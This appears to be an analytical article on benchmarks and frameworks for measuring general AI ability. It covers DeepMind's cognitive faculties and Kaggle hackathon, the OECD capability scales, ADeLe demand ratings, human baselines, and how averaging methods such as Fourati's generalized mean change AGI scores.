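Good benchmarks already existed for problem solving, perception and world knowledge, but Burnell and colleagues found large gaps elsewhere. To fill them, they announced a hackathon in March 2026 with Kaggle, Google's platform for data-science competitions. Entrants had from 17 March to 16 April to build tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions or social cognition, and could run them on leading models. Prizes totaled $200,000, of which the best two entries in each of the five tracks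 would receive $10,000 each and the four best overall $25,000 each.

Turn Bench won a track prize for executive functions. One of its two designers describes it in *Designing Games for LLMs (and winning a DeepMind hackathon)*. In its farm games, a player chooses each turn between gathering resources and building a farm that will produce them later. The goal changes partway through, and the player may have to abandon the original plan. In its battle games, the player has three creatures with hidden strengths and weaknesses and must find out by trial which do well against the opponent's.

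The failures were often simple. In a farming game, Anthropic's Claude Haiku spent five days building a farm that could no longer be ready in time. It wrote that this was a "critical mistake", then kept building. In a battle game, Qwen3-30B, an Alibaba model, found an ideal match-up on its third turn but spent more turns confirming that the alternatives were worse. When it settled on a strategy around turn 13, the strengths and weaknesses had reversed.

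Five people tried the games and found them trivial, which makes the models' failures striking, but DeepMind's framework calls for a much larger, representative sample. To save computing costs, the software awards a win in the farm games as soon as a model switches to the right strategy, without requiring the model to carry it out. The designer concedes that Turn Bench does not closely resemble real work and that its results have not been shown to hold when the prompts change.

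Before turning to executive functions, the same designer had considered testing metacognition with bets. A model would choose whether to answer a question or abstain, and stake money on the choice. If the model tries to maximise its expected winnings, a tester can work out its confidence from its bets. Betting has an advantage over asking for a percentage, because a model may state a sensible confidence but not act on it.

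Other entrants measured metacognition differently. *Prajna-Bench* (2026) tested seven models on 100 items in three separate runs, and overall scores ranged from 0.30 for Google's Gemma-3-27B to 0.58 for Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. *The Metacognitive Probe* (Oliveira, 2026) describes another benchmark, which was on Kaggle the same month. It measures how well a model's confidence matches its correctness on five dimensions, but Oliveira warns that it is not a validated metacognition scale. A model's "metacognition" score may therefore depend on which test is used.

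The judging also attracted criticism. *AI Slop Just Won $25,000 from DeepMind*, an opinion piece on nocode.tech, reports that one grand prize went to GAUGE, a test of whether models recognise their own uncertainty, and that forum users accused another grand-prize winner of submitting AI-generated work. The article only relays the accusation, so it is weak evidence about that entry. Whether a benchmark measures the intended ability also matters more than who or what wrote it. Entrants had only a month to establish that and collect human results, so their benchmarks are better seen as candidate tests than as finished measures of five faculties.

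### The OECD's nine scales

The OECD published its AI Capability Indicators in 2025 to help governments follow AI progress without interpreting benchmark results. The OECD lists nine scales, six of which cover thinking and communication: language, creativity, problem solving, social interaction, metacognition (together with critical thinking), and memory (together with knowledge and learning). The other three cover vision, manipulation and robotic intelligence. The *OECD AI Capability Indicators Technical Report* (Bortolaso, 2025) lists ten scales for the companion volume, adding consciousness to these nine.

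Each scale has five levels. Level 1 is for problems that AI has already solved, such as the kind of information retrieval Google Search does, and level 5 is for AI that reproduces every aspect of the human ability. Each step up is meant to require a different kind of ability, such as coping with a new sort of situation, and not just a higher score. A core group of 30 computer scientists, psychologists and assessment experts helped develop the scales over five years, and 25 researchers reviewed them.

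Experts rate AI at the highest level of a scale at which it performs robustly and reliably. They use benchmarks, competitions and studies of individual systems where these exist, and their own judgement otherwise. Using judgement allows the OECD to cover social interaction and creativity, for which few formal tests exist, but outsiders cannot recalculate the ratings that depend on it. The OECD acknowledges that some scales compare AI with average people and others with experts, so the same level on two scales may represent different human standards.

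The OECD suggests that level 5 on all nine scales could be a benchmark for human-level general intelligence. But it rates the state of the art across AI as a whole, including language models, robots and specialised programs, and acknowledges that a particular system may lack some of the rated abilities. AI could therefore reach level 5 on every scale with a different specialised system for each. A test for AGI based on the scales would have to apply all nine to one system.

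The published ratings date from November 2024, so they don't show what systems can do in late 2026. The OECD has since compared AI capabilities with what occupations require. Digital Watch's *New OECD measure compares AI and job capabilities* reports that the gap between the two was smallest for office and administrative support, followed by production work and by food preparation and serving. A small gap means a job is more exposed to current AI, but the OECD does not treat it as a forecast of job losses.

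### Rating tasks and systems on the same scales

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues, 2025) introduces 18 scales for rating what a task demands. Eleven cover cognitive abilities such as attention, verbal comprehension, logical reasoning and modelling other minds, and five cover fields of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual the task is, because a system may have memorised a common question, and how much work it involves, because ten easy sums are harder to get entirely right than one. Each scale starts at 0, for no demand, and has no upper limit, though the highest label so far is "5+".

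Zhou and colleagues wrote a description with three examples for every level of every scale. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o use these descriptions to rate 16,108 text questions from 20 benchmarks, which produced 289,944 ratings. GPT-4o's ratings on a sample of questions had an average correlation of 0.86 with a consensus of five human raters. The team calls the set of rated questions ADeLe, short for annotated demand levels.

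They then ran 15 language models on the questions and calculated each model's ability on each scale. To measure a model's knowledge of natural science, for example, they looked at how often it succeeded at each level of demand for that knowledge. They left out questions on which any other demand was higher, since a model might fail those for another reason. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the results, which in simplified form is

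probability of success = 1 / (1 + e^(k(d − a)))

where *d* is the demand, *k* is the steepness of the curve and *a* is the model's ability. When *d* equals *a*, the probability is one half. An ability of 4 therefore means that a model succeeds on about half of the questions at level 4, provided that their other demands are no higher.

Meta's Llama-3.1-405B had an ability score of 4.3 in natural science and answered 62% of the relevant questions correctly. If the hardest 699 questions each appeared 500 times in the test, the model's average would fall below 40%, but its ability score would still be 4.3. Unlike a percentile, the ability score also does not depend on who else took the test.

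The same scales can help explain why a system fails a task. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales, facing a task with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. The system is likely to fail because its ability on the second scale is 2 and the task requires 4, and its high ability on the third scale does not make up for the difference.

Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical model for each AI system to predict whether it would answer a given question correctly. The model's inputs were the 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard the answer was to guess. They evaluated the predictions with AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen question the system got right had a higher prediction than a randomly chosen question it got wrong. Random predictions give an AUROC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

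On new questions from familiar tasks, predictions from the demand ratings averaged 0.84, as good as those from a language model fine-tuned to predict success from the question's wording. On new tasks, the ratings scored 0.81 and the fine-tuned model 0.79. On new benchmarks, the ratings' score fell to 0.75, while the fine-tuned model's fell much more sharply. The ratings are therefore most useful on unfamiliar work, where developers most need them, although they are also less reliable there.

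Microsoft's *ADeLe*, an article about the 2026 *Nature* version of the study, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama-3.1-405B perform on new tasks. The 88% appears to be the AUROC of 0.88 for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, which is not a percentage of correct predictions. In the preprint, the AUROC for GPT-4o on new tasks was 0.85.

The profiles also help explain disagreements about whether AI can reason. Microsoft notes that the same model may score above 90% on an easy reasoning test and below 15% on a harder one. Among the 15 models, those trained to reason at length were better at logic, mathematics, identifying relevant information and modelling other minds. The last result is tentative because only about 300 questions tested that ability. Knowledge depended mostly on a model's size.

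Many benchmarks turned out to measure something other than what their designers intended. The ADeLe Team (2026) checked 14 benchmarks against their designers' claims. For nine of them, none of the abilities the designers claimed to measure passed the check. One logical reasoning benchmark, based on a civil service exam, also required a good deal of knowledge and other abilities.

The question set has become dated. It contains only text, and too few of its questions are hard enough to challenge strong models. OpenAI's o1, the best model Zhou and colleagues tested, answered 84% correctly, and much stronger models have come out since. The scales have room for harder questions, which still need to be written.

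### The four lists compared

| | Hendrycks and colleagues | Burnell and colleagues | OECD | Zhou and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parts | 10 domains | 10 faculties | 9 scales | 18 scales |
| Origin of the list | CHC theory | Psychology, neuroscience and cognitive science | Human abilities used at work | Psychology, animal cognition and AI research |
| Basis of a system's result | Points for passing specified tasks | Rank within a sample of adults | Experts' rating of AI as a whole, from 1 to 5 | Level of demand at which it succeeds half the time |
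| Speed | Own domain | Measured across all faculties | No scale | No scale |
| Working memory | Own domain | Within executive functions | No scale of its own | No scale |
| Learning and memory | Storage and retrieval domains | Two faculties | One scale, together with knowledge | Learning combined with abstraction; no memory scale |
| Metacognition | No domain | Own faculty | One scale, with critical thinking | Three scales |
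| Planning | 1 point, within reasoning | Within executive functions | No scale of its own | No scale of its own |
| Social ability | Spread over several domains | Composite faculty | Own scale | One scale |
| Creativity | Partly under retrieval | Spread over several faculties | Own scale | No scale |
| Bodily skill | Almost entirely excluded | Motor control, within generation | Two scales | No scale |

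Factor analysis helped settle which list of abilities is right for humans, but similar statistical methods have given conflicting answers for language models. The ADeLe Team cites studies that found one, two or three underlying abilities. Since factor analysis detects only abilities on which the models differ, the results change as new models appear.

A list of abilities could also be judged by how well it predicts success on new tasks. Only Zhou and colleagues have published such a test for their list, and it does not single out one correct division, since six of their scales predicted almost as well as the full set. The ADeLe Team itself concludes that the initial choice of abilities matters fairly little, as long as someone then checks which ones help with prediction. A short list may be enough to predict whether a model will succeed, but a longer one is more useful for finding out why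 it failed.

### Abilities that are hard to place

Speed is an ability in people, and Hendrycks and colleagues give it a tenth of the AGI score. But an AI company can speed up a model by running it on faster chips, without changing what it knows or how it reasons. Burnell and colleagues exclude speed from their faculties for this reason, though they accept that it is partly cognitive, since a good strategy saves time. They want testers to record speed for every faculty, because a system that fixes a bug in one minute is more useful than one that takes six hours. This seems better because it keeps the information without counting a hardware upgrade as a gain in intelligence. Removing the speed domain from the AGI score and weighting the other nine equally would raise GPT-5 from 57% to 60% and leave GPT-4 at 27%.

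Learning and memory are harder to separate, because nobody can remember what they never learned. Burnell and colleagues define learning as acquiring knowledge and memory as keeping it. A tester can tell them apart by testing a system right after the lesson and again two days later. A system that fails both tests has not learned the material, while one that fails only the second has forgotten it. Hendrycks and colleagues test storage only after the delay, so their tests cannot distinguish a failure to learn from forgetting.

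A model with fixed weights can learn the rules of a new game in one conversation but not retain them for the next. Under the two-part test, this is a failure of memory. DeepMind's rule sets aside claims about how a system works, including the objection that the model never learned the rules because nothing inside it changed permanently. Separating learning from memory is useful for diagnosis, but a scorecard that averaged the two could penalise the same weakness twice.

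People read with their eyes or fingertips, but a language model receives text as tokens, which are short pieces of text converted into numbers. Burnell and colleagues count this as a form of perception, alongside vision and hearing. They point out that converting text to tokens loses information, as other kinds of perception do, which is one reason models have had trouble with spelling. They also call it an "easier" version of reading, because the model does not have to find the letters in an image. They therefore say that an AGI should, at a minimum, understand a text as well as a person who sees it on a page.

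This standard is sensible, but Burnell and colleagues' classification is awkward. It lists language comprehension three times under perception, for words that a system sees, hears or receives as tokens. If perception had a single score, a model's skill with tokens could offset poor vision. It would be clearer to report language comprehension once and test separately whether a system can get words from a page or a recording.

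Planning is a small part of most of the lists. Hendrycks and colleagues give it one point out of 100. Burnell and colleagues make it one of six executive functions and also treat it as central to problem solving, so a poor planner would probably do badly at problem solving too. *Kaggle AGI Progress 2026* (2026), an entry in the executive functions track, tests planning by having models schedule shifts, which also requires keeping track of many constraints. A separate planning score would help anyone deciding whether to give a system a long project, even if psychologists do not regard planning as a broad ability.

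Social skill is easier to justify as a category of its own. A system may work out what someone believes and still respond tactlessly, so a test of theory of mind is not enough. Burnell and colleagues include cooperation, negotiation, persuasion and deception, and note that the last two could be harmful. A high score for social cognition is therefore not always desirable. A system that could not deceive anyone would lose marks on a complete test of their list, though many people would prefer such a system.

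The lists differ most over creativity. The OECD rates creativity on a scale but has few formal tests to support the ratings. Burnell and colleagues leave it out as a faculty because a creative work has to be both new and good, and people disagree about what is good. They would instead test what contributes to creativity, such as knowledge and the ability to produce varied ideas. Hendrycks and colleagues test the production of ideas under memory retrieval, for example by asking for uses for a pencil. A long list of uses shows fluency but is poor evidence that a system could write a good novel or come up with a new scientific theory.

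Machines also have abilities that people lack. Burnell and colleagues mention sensing distances with lasers and generating images directly, but leave both for a future version of their list. Hendrycks and colleagues, however, already count generating images toward human-level intelligence. The OECD distinguishes between doing human tasks faster or more accurately and doing things people cannot do at all, and it may extend its scales to the second kind. An assessment of whether a system matches a person can leave such abilities out, but they may matter more than anything on the list for judging what the system could do in the world.

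## Human parity and the choice of comparison group

Human parity is performance equal to a stated point in a stated group of people, on the same tasks and under stated conditions. A claim of parity is hard to check if any of these is missing. Suppose that scores on a reasoning test are normally distributed among all adults, graduates and specialists, with the same spread in each group. If graduates average one standard deviation above all adults and specialists average two, a system at the 84th percentile of all adults is at the 50th percentile of graduates and the 16th of specialists. Its developer and a critic could therefore truthfully describe the same score as well above or well below human level, depending on which group they choose.

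### Which people

Burnell and colleagues propose comparing systems with a demographically representative sample of adults who have at least an upper secondary education, equivalent to finishing high school in the United States. They want a broad sample to measure the full range of human ability, but they also want to know how a system would cope with real situations, which often require abilities that people develop fully only in adulthood and sharpen through schooling. As a compromise, they exclude children and adults who left school early. University graduates and experts appear in proportion to their numbers, so a sample of a thousand would contain few doctors and probably no research mathematicians. Burnell and colleagues do not specify a country, although the share of adults who finish upper secondary school varies widely between countries, and the sample is more selective where that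 share is small.

Hendrycks and colleagues use a well-educated adult as their standard, but they do not recruit a sample of such people. Each item in their AGI score has its own comparison group, often whoever took an existing test, so the standard may be lower than it sounds.

| Item | Comparison | Requirement for full points |
|---|---|---|
| Fluency, such as listing uses for a pencil | The typical well-educated adult | Do at least as well |
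| Matrix puzzles | A human population | 90th percentile |
| Science | Students who take Advanced Placement exams | Top grade in two subjects, often the 80th percentile or better in each |
| Writing | People who take the GRE, an exam for applicants to graduate school | 4 out of 6 |
| Transcribing clear speech | Human listeners | Fewer than 5.83% of words wrong |
| Algebra | Pupils in state and national mathematics competitions | Solve problems at that level |

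The pass mark for some items appears to be lower than the human average, as with SPACE, the spatial reasoning test. Other items are probably beyond most people, such as recalling nearly all of a 20-word list after two days of other experience. A score of 100% therefore does not correspond to a percentile in any group, and GPT-5's 57% does not mean that it outperforms 57% of people.

Neither standard measures parity with skilled workers. An employer who wants a machine to do accounts will compare it with accountants, but most adults in a representative sample have never done the job. Burnell and colleagues count medical and legal knowledge as part of the memory faculty, but a system could beat the median adult on medical questions and still know far less than a nurse. They recommend testing a system on the actual work before deploying it, and they expect such tests to be the better guide to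 economic effects. OpenAI's 2018 definition of AGI, which refers to "most economically valuable work", also implies a comparison with people who do that work for a living.

Comparing AI with top experts is useful for judging whether it can contribute to research or help someone build a weapon. Expert performance is a strange standard for a whole scorecard, because nobody is a top expert in every domain and a system that met it would surpass every human.

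Expert comparisons also depend heavily on who the experts were. Under *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI, developers who use a human baseline should state how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and how much time they had. They should also report important differences between the human and AI tests. Developers without a human baseline should explain why and offer another way to interpret the result, such as the scores of earlier models or a summary of expert judgements.

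### DeepMind's percentile profiles

Burnell and colleagues' cognitive profile would consist of ten percentiles, one for each faculty. They would calculate an overall score in each faculty for every person in the sample and for the AI system, then work out what percentage of the people the system outperforms. If the system scored higher on attention than 130 of 200 adults, its attention would be at the 65th percentile.

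The simplest way to score a faculty is to combine the results of all its tasks. Burnell and colleagues suggest that item response theory might be more reliable. This statistical method uses the same set of answers to estimate how difficult each question is and how able each test-taker is, so a correct answer to a hard question can reveal more than a correct answer to an easy one.

They describe three possible profiles.

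| Profile | Their interpretation |
|---|---|
| Below the median in at least one faculty | The system has significant cognitive weaknesses and will probably struggle in some real situations |
| Above the median in all ten faculties | The system will probably do well in many real situations |
| At the 99th percentile in all ten faculties | The system can match almost anyone in the sample across all the faculties |

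The graph for the third profile shows a system that outperforms the best human score in every faculty, which is a stricter standard than the one in the text. Burnell and colleagues mention this standard but point out that the uncertainty around a maximum is hard to quantify. The maximum also depends on sample size, since adding people can raise it but never lower it. Even for the 99th percentile, they want further checks before anyone draws conclusions, because no practical sample covers the full range of human ability.

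Percentiles are easier to interpret than points, but they give only a rank. On an easy test, nearly every adult may score between 95% and 100%. A system that scored 94% would then rank near the bottom of the sample, though it made only slightly more mistakes than most people. On a harder test with widely spread scores, a difference of one percentage point would barely change its rank.

### How many people beat the median at everything

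Few people would score above the median in all ten faculties, even though half the sample is above the median in any one of them. If the ten abilities were independent, the probability would be (1/2)^10, or 1 in 1,024.

Human abilities are positively correlated, so a person is more likely to be above the median in every domain than if the abilities were independent. If the abilities follow normal distributions and every pair has a correlation of 0.5, the proportion of people above the median in every domain rises to 1 in 11.

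A simple model produces this result. Give each person a general component *G* and ten specific components, *S*₁ to *S*₁₀. All eleven are independent draws from the same normal distribution, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Each ability combines the general component with one specific component:

ability *i* = (*G* + *S*ᵢ) / √2

Any two abilities share *G*, which gives them a correlation of 0.5. A person is above the median in ability *i* when *G* + *S*ᵢ is greater than 0, which means *S*ᵢ is greater than −*G*. The person is above the median in all ten when −*G* is smaller than all ten specific components. Since −*G* has the same distribution as each of them, each of the eleven numbers is equally likely to be the smallest. The probability that a person is above the median in all ten is therefore 1 in 11.

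A correlation of 0.5 is plausible because the best weighted sum of ten such abilities would then capture 55% of the variation between people, which is within the 40 to 60% that Krakauer gives as typical for human test batteries. If the sum captured only 40%, the correlation would be one third, and about 1 person in 23 would be above the median in all ten abilities.

The same model gives results for other bars.

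| Bar in all ten abilities | People above it if abilities are independent | People above it if every pair correlates at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 14th percentile | About 1 in 5 | 1 in 2 |
| 50th percentile | 1 in 1,024 | 1 in 11 |
| 90th percentile | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 in 620 |
| 99th percentile | 1 in 100 billion billion | About 1 in 100,000 |

If abilities had correlations of 0.5 with each other, ten out of eleven people would fit the first of DeepMind's profiles, the one with "significant cognitive weaknesses". A typical person's weakest ability would be at about the 14th percentile. Being below the median in some ability is normal for a human, so it is weak evidence that a machine lacks general intelligence.

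Burnell and colleagues write that a system above the median in every faculty can match the abilities of at least half the sample. This is true of each faculty separately, but the half it matches differs from one faculty to the next. A system just above the median in every faculty would outperform only about 1 in 11 people in all ten. About as many people would outperform it in all ten, and everyone else would be better at some things and worse at others. Even if a system were at the 99th percentile in every faculty, about 1 in 15 people would outperform it in at least one.

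A perfect AGI score requires full marks in all 47 abilities that make up Hendrycks and colleagues' ten domains. Someone with a 95% chance of full marks in each ability would get a perfect score only about 9% of the time if the results were independent. Correlations between the results would raise that figure, but Hendrycks and colleagues are right to describe 100% as the score of a highly proficient person and not of an ordinary graduate.

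A machine meant to replace human versatility may fairly face a stricter test than any one person, because it has to do whatever the person in its place would have done. People specialise, so their weaknesses often do little harm. Someone with a poor sense of direction can avoid driving a taxi, and a taxi company can hire someone else. Copies of a machine also share its weaknesses. In a random group of five people, the chance that at least one is above the median in a particular ability is 97%, whereas five copies of a system that is below the median are all below it.

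This reply is convincing if the purpose is to decide how much human work a system could take over. A test that most people would fail is harder to justify if the purpose is to decide whether a machine's intelligence is as general as a person's. A minimum score near the 14th percentile in every faculty would allow for the ordinary unevenness of human abilities but still exclude a system like GPT-5, which scored zero for storing long-term memories.

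Random variation makes it even harder to show parity in every faculty. Burnell and colleagues warn that an AI system may give very different results when it repeats a complex task. Suppose a system has a 90% chance of scoring above the median in each faculty. If the variation is independent between faculties, it will score above the median in all ten only 35% of the time. A system that deserved to pass could therefore fail a single round of testing, which is one reason Burnell and colleagues want testers to report the uncertainty around every estimate.

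### The ceiling on a human standard

Once a system meets a human standard, further improvement does not change its score. GPT-5 earned all 10 points for mathematics in 2025. In 2026, OpenAI used AI to help make computer-checked progress on the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) cites this work as an example of rapid gains at the upper limit of what models can do. The system OpenAI used could still earn no more than the same 10 points for mathematics.

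Percentiles also can't show how far a system exceeds the sample, since outperforming everyone narrowly or by a large margin gives the same result. A representative sample would contain few mathematicians, so a system could reach the top of it in mathematics long before it matched the best mathematicians.

The ceiling on scores does no harm when the question is whether a system matches an educated adult, and it prevents exceptional mathematical ability from making up for a lack of memory. But anyone following the scores over time would see the same mathematics score for a system that passes exams and one that makes progress on problems no human had solved. Scales without an upper limit, such as those of Zhou and colleagues, could show the difference.

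A high score can also conceal failures at easy tasks. Kelly and colleagues at Google gave 18 models 544 prompts chosen to be simple, such as a request to count how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models were right 96 to 98% of the time on a single attempt. Their average fell to 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently across repeated attempts and closely related versions of a prompt. Of all the wrong answers, 73% involved visual perception.

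Anyone claiming parity should report the number of attempts allowed, among other conditions. If one success in several attempts is enough, the best models look perfect on this benchmark. A person who can count mugs will usually get the answer right every time, so a fair comparison would test the consistency of both people and models.

### How well researchers measure people

Burnell and colleagues would give people the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools as the AI system. Tools matter because they can change what a task measures. If a system can search the internet during a history test, the result reflects its skill at searching, and comparing it with people who have to rely on memory would be misleading. Letting people search too makes the comparison fair, but the test still doesn't measure memory.

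Equal conditions are hard to achieve even for a simple question about a picture. In *HumanVQA*, Kang, Wang and colleagues (2026) reviewed 101 papers that introduced benchmarks of such questions. Of these, 52 reported no human baseline, and another 28 gave a human score without the number of participants. Only one paper stated a time limit for its human participants, and only one gave the screen resolution.

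To see how much such details matter, Kang and colleagues tested people on 960 questions from ten benchmarks, varying how long participants saw the image and whether they knew the question beforehand. In the main experiment, each question had two possible answers, so guessing would give 50% accuracy. The table shows the results for the online participants.

| Time to view the image | When people saw the question | Human accuracy |
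|---|---|---|
| 80 milliseconds | Only after the image | 66.9% |
| 80 milliseconds | Before and after the image | 68.7% |
| As long as they wanted | Only after the image | 75.8% |
| As long as they wanted | Before and after the image | 81.0% |

Of the 20 models in the study, 13 beat people in the first condition but only six did in the last. This contrast exaggerates the usual ambiguity, since few people would consider an 80-millisecond glimpse a fair test. But even when people had unlimited viewing time, knowing the question beforehand raised their accuracy by about 5 points, and benchmark papers rarely describe such details. The answer format mattered more. When Kang and colleagues restored the original two to five answer options for 192 of the questions, human accuracy fell by 16 to 21 points. The models' accuracy fell by a similar amount, so comparing people on one format with models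 on the other would be badly misleading.

Published baselines can also be hard to reproduce. On V*, a benchmark about small details in large images, the published human accuracy is 98.95%, but participants in the new study by Kang and colleagues reached at most 60.6%. The comparison is approximate because the study used only 96 of the questions and changed the answer format. Participants also could not zoom in, and some details may have been too small to see on the screen. On one V* question, 13 of 14 models that processed the image and question together were correct, while at most two of five people were correct in any condition. A model may outscore people on such questions because it had access to more detail in the image, rather than because it has better visual abilities.

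Kang and colleagues recommend showing people the question first and letting them view the image for as long as they want. People and models should have the same items, answer options and scoring. For questions that depend on fine detail, people should be able to zoom in, or the published result should carry a warning that the display limited it. These steps would make baselines comparable, although the baselines still would not measure the best people can do.

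Sample size determines how precisely a system can be ranked among people. If a system is at the median, a random sample of 100 people will usually place it within about 10 percentile points of its true rank, and a sample of 1,000 within about 3. Beating all five people in a small study is weak evidence of a high rank, because a system at the 55th percentile would do so about 5% of the time. To show with similar confidence that it is at the 99th percentile or higher, a system would have to beat every one of about 300 people. DeepMind's third profile would require this in all ten faculties.

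These calculations assume a random sample. If people who sign up for online studies are unusually good or bad at tests, recruiting more of them will not correct the error. Their effort matters too, since a flat fee rewards people for finishing rather than for being right. Kang and colleagues used eight attention checks and excluded people who failed more than two. Of their 100 online participants, 84 passed all eight. Such checks can identify people who click at random, but not people who make half an effort. DeepMind's protocol does not specify how to pay participants or whether to reward accuracy.

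DeepMind has not yet shown how well its protocol works. The systems and the human sample in its March 2026 paper are hypothetical. When Burnell and colleagues announced the framework, they said collecting human baselines was the second of three steps, but DeepMind does not appear to have published any for the ten faculties by early December 2026. Until it does, nobody can calculate a real system's profile or say whether any system is above the human median in all ten.

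## Combining separate abilities into one number

GPT-5's AGI score of 57% combines ten domain scores that range from zero for storing long-term memories to full marks for mathematics. Burnell and colleagues publish ten separate percentiles instead of a total. Anyone who wants a single number has to decide how much strength in one domain may offset weakness in another, which is called compensability.

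### What an average assumes

The AGI score is the arithmetic mean of the ten domain percentages, so a gain in one domain fully offsets an equal loss in another. For example, a system that falls from 10% to 0% in memory keeps the same score if it rises from 90% to 100% in mathematics.

Averaging the domain scores assumes that strength in one domain can make up for weakness in another. This assumption doesn't affect the definition of AGI as a score of 100%, because a system can average 100% only by scoring 100% in every domain. It does affect every lower score, including those of both systems that Hendrycks and colleagues have graded.

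Any equally weighted average also ignores which abilities can substitute for each other. For example, a long context window can partly replace long-term memory, but skill at calculus can't.

### The generalized mean

In *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, first posted in October 2025, Fares Fourati of the Saudi university KAUST argues that general intelligence requires "coherent sufficiency", meaning adequate ability in every essential domain. He points out that human abilities tend to be correlated, that limited working memory can impair reasoning, and that the weakest component often limits a complex engineered system.

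The first of these points is weak evidence, because a correlation across people does not show that one weakness in a machine will hold back its other abilities. GPT-5 earned full marks for mathematics despite having no long-term storage. The argument is more convincing for work that needs several abilities at once. For example, an assistant on a three-month project has to reason about the work and remember what happened in the first week.

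Fourati replaces the arithmetic mean with a family of averages called generalized means. For domain scores *s*₁ to *s*ₙ, written as fractions of 1, the formula is

*M*ₚ = ((*s*₁ᵖ + *s*₂ᵖ + … + *s*ₙᵖ) / *n*)^(1/*p*)

The exponent *p* sets the compensability, which is how much high scores can make up for low ones. When *p* is 1, the formula gives the arithmetic mean. The formula is undefined at *p* = 0, but as *p* approaches 0 the result approaches the geometric mean, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* scores. When *p* is −1, the formula gives the harmonic mean, which is *n* divided by the sum of 1/*s* over all scores *s*. Lower values of *p* give the weakest scores more influence.

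| Exponent *p* | Average | Result for scores of 90% and 10% | Result for scores of 50% and 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Arithmetic mean | 50% | 50% |
| 0 | Geometric mean | 30% | 50% |
| −1 | Harmonic mean | 18% | 50% |
| Toward −∞ | Lowest score | 10% | 50% |

Even the geometric mean lets high scores compensate considerably for low ones. Mariani, Ciommi and Recchioni (2024) point out that averages of this kind are still compensatory on a transformed scale. For the geometric mean, that scale is logarithmic, so doubling one score makes up for halving another. Scores of 90% and 10% therefore give the same result as two scores of 30%.

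The United Nations Development Programme faced the same choice with its Human Development Index, which combines life expectancy, education and income. According to VoxEU's *Valuing longevity in the Human Development Index*, the programme switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010 so that the three would no longer be perfect substitutes. *What the new HDI tells us about Africa*, published by New York University's Development Research Institute (NYU DRI), defends the change on the grounds that the less a country has of something, the more it benefits from an improvement. A critical reply, NYU DRI's *Human Development Index Debate Round 2* (2010), held the data constant and found that the new formula substantially lowered the scores of many countries in sub-Saharan Africa.

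The geometric mean of a set of scores is never higher than their arithmetic mean, so a lower number is not in itself an error. The Human Development Index switched from an arithmetic to a geometric mean in 2010, which lowered countries' scores without making anyone poorer or less healthy. Likewise, a lower score for GPT-5 under a geometric mean does not show that the model is less capable than people thought.

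To avoid depending on a single value of *p*, Fourati calculated the mean for many values between −1 and 1 and averaged the results. He stopped at −1 because at lower values the mean hardly responds to progress outside the weakest domain.

| Average | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean (*p* = 1) | 27% | 58% |
| *p* = 0.5 | 16% | 50% |
| Geometric mean (*p* = 0) | 0% | 16% |
| Harmonic mean (*p* = −1) | 0% | 0% |
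| Fourati's measure (average over *p* from −1 to 1) | 7% | 24% |

He used the first published scores for GPT-5, which added up to 58%. The corrected scores add up to 57% and give about 23% on his measure.

### What a zero does to the result

GPT-5's corrected domain scores are 90, 100, 100, 70, 40, 0, 40, 40, 60 and 30%. Multiplying by zero gives zero, so the true geometric mean is zero no matter how good the other nine scores are. Fourati avoids this by replacing any zero with a small constant, *c*. The geometric mean is then

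(0.9 × 1 × 1 × 0.7 × 0.4 × *c* × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.6 × 0.3)^(1/10) = (0.00726 × *c*)^(1/10)

Fourati set *c* to 0.000001, which gives about 15%. Setting it to 0.01, still only 1% of full marks, would have given about 39%. The table repeats the calculation for the other averages and for hypothetical versions of GPT-5 with better storage.

| GPT-5's storage score | Arithmetic | Geometric | Harmonic | Fourati's measure |
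|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, replaced with 0.000001 | 57% | 15% | 0% | 23% |
| 0, replaced with 0.01 | 57% | 39% | 9% | 36% |
| 10% | 58% | 49% | 37% | 48% |
| 100% | 67% | 61% | 55% | 61% |

Fourati's constant affects the geometric mean, although he describes it as small enough not to affect the scores. His description is true only of the individual domain scores. The first two rows describe the same system, but their geometric means differ by 23 points. That is more than the improvement from GPT-4 to GPT-5, which is about 15 points with Fourati's constant.

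The third row shows the effect of adding a crude memory that earns one of the ten points for storage. The arithmetic mean would rise by only one point, but the geometric mean would rise from 15% to 49% and Fourati's measure from 23% to 48%. Making the memory perfect would then add only another 12 or 13 points to either of the last two. Fourati considers large gains from fixing a bottleneck a strength of his measure. Some extra reward is reasonable, because having some memory is very different from having none. But most of this jump comes from the choice of constant, and no test result can show that 0.000001 is better than 0.01.

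The combined score also depends on how the domains are divided. If storing and retrieving long-term memories counted as one domain, GPT-5 would score 20% in it and would no longer have a zero in any domain. The arithmetic mean would rise by only four points, but the geometric mean would rise from 15% to 54%.

The opposite happens when someone divides the domains more finely. Fourati recalculated each of GPT-5's domain scores as a geometric mean of the scores for the abilities within it, using the original weights. Reasoning fell from 70% to 19%, and hearing and vision fell from 60% and 40% to about 1% each. He concludes that the published domain scores are inflated and that even 24% is an upper bound on GPT-5's general competence. But a zero for an ability, such as GPT-5's for visual reasoning, often means only that a system missed a pass mark, so the geometric mean treats even a near miss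 as a complete absence of the ability.

A geometric mean can still be useful when every score is well above zero, because the constant then has no effect. When a system scores zero on an ability, it is clearer to report the geometric mean as zero and name the missing ability.

### Does the stricter score agree with other tests?

Fourati argues that his measure is more valid than the arithmetic mean because its results are closer to scores on outside benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18% and 10% on ARC-AGI-2, a harder successor to Chollet's ARC puzzles. Both scores are closer to the 24% his measure gives GPT-5 than to the arithmetic mean of 58%. He also cites a reasoning benchmark on which GPT-4 scored about 6%, which is close to his 7% and far from the mean of 27%.

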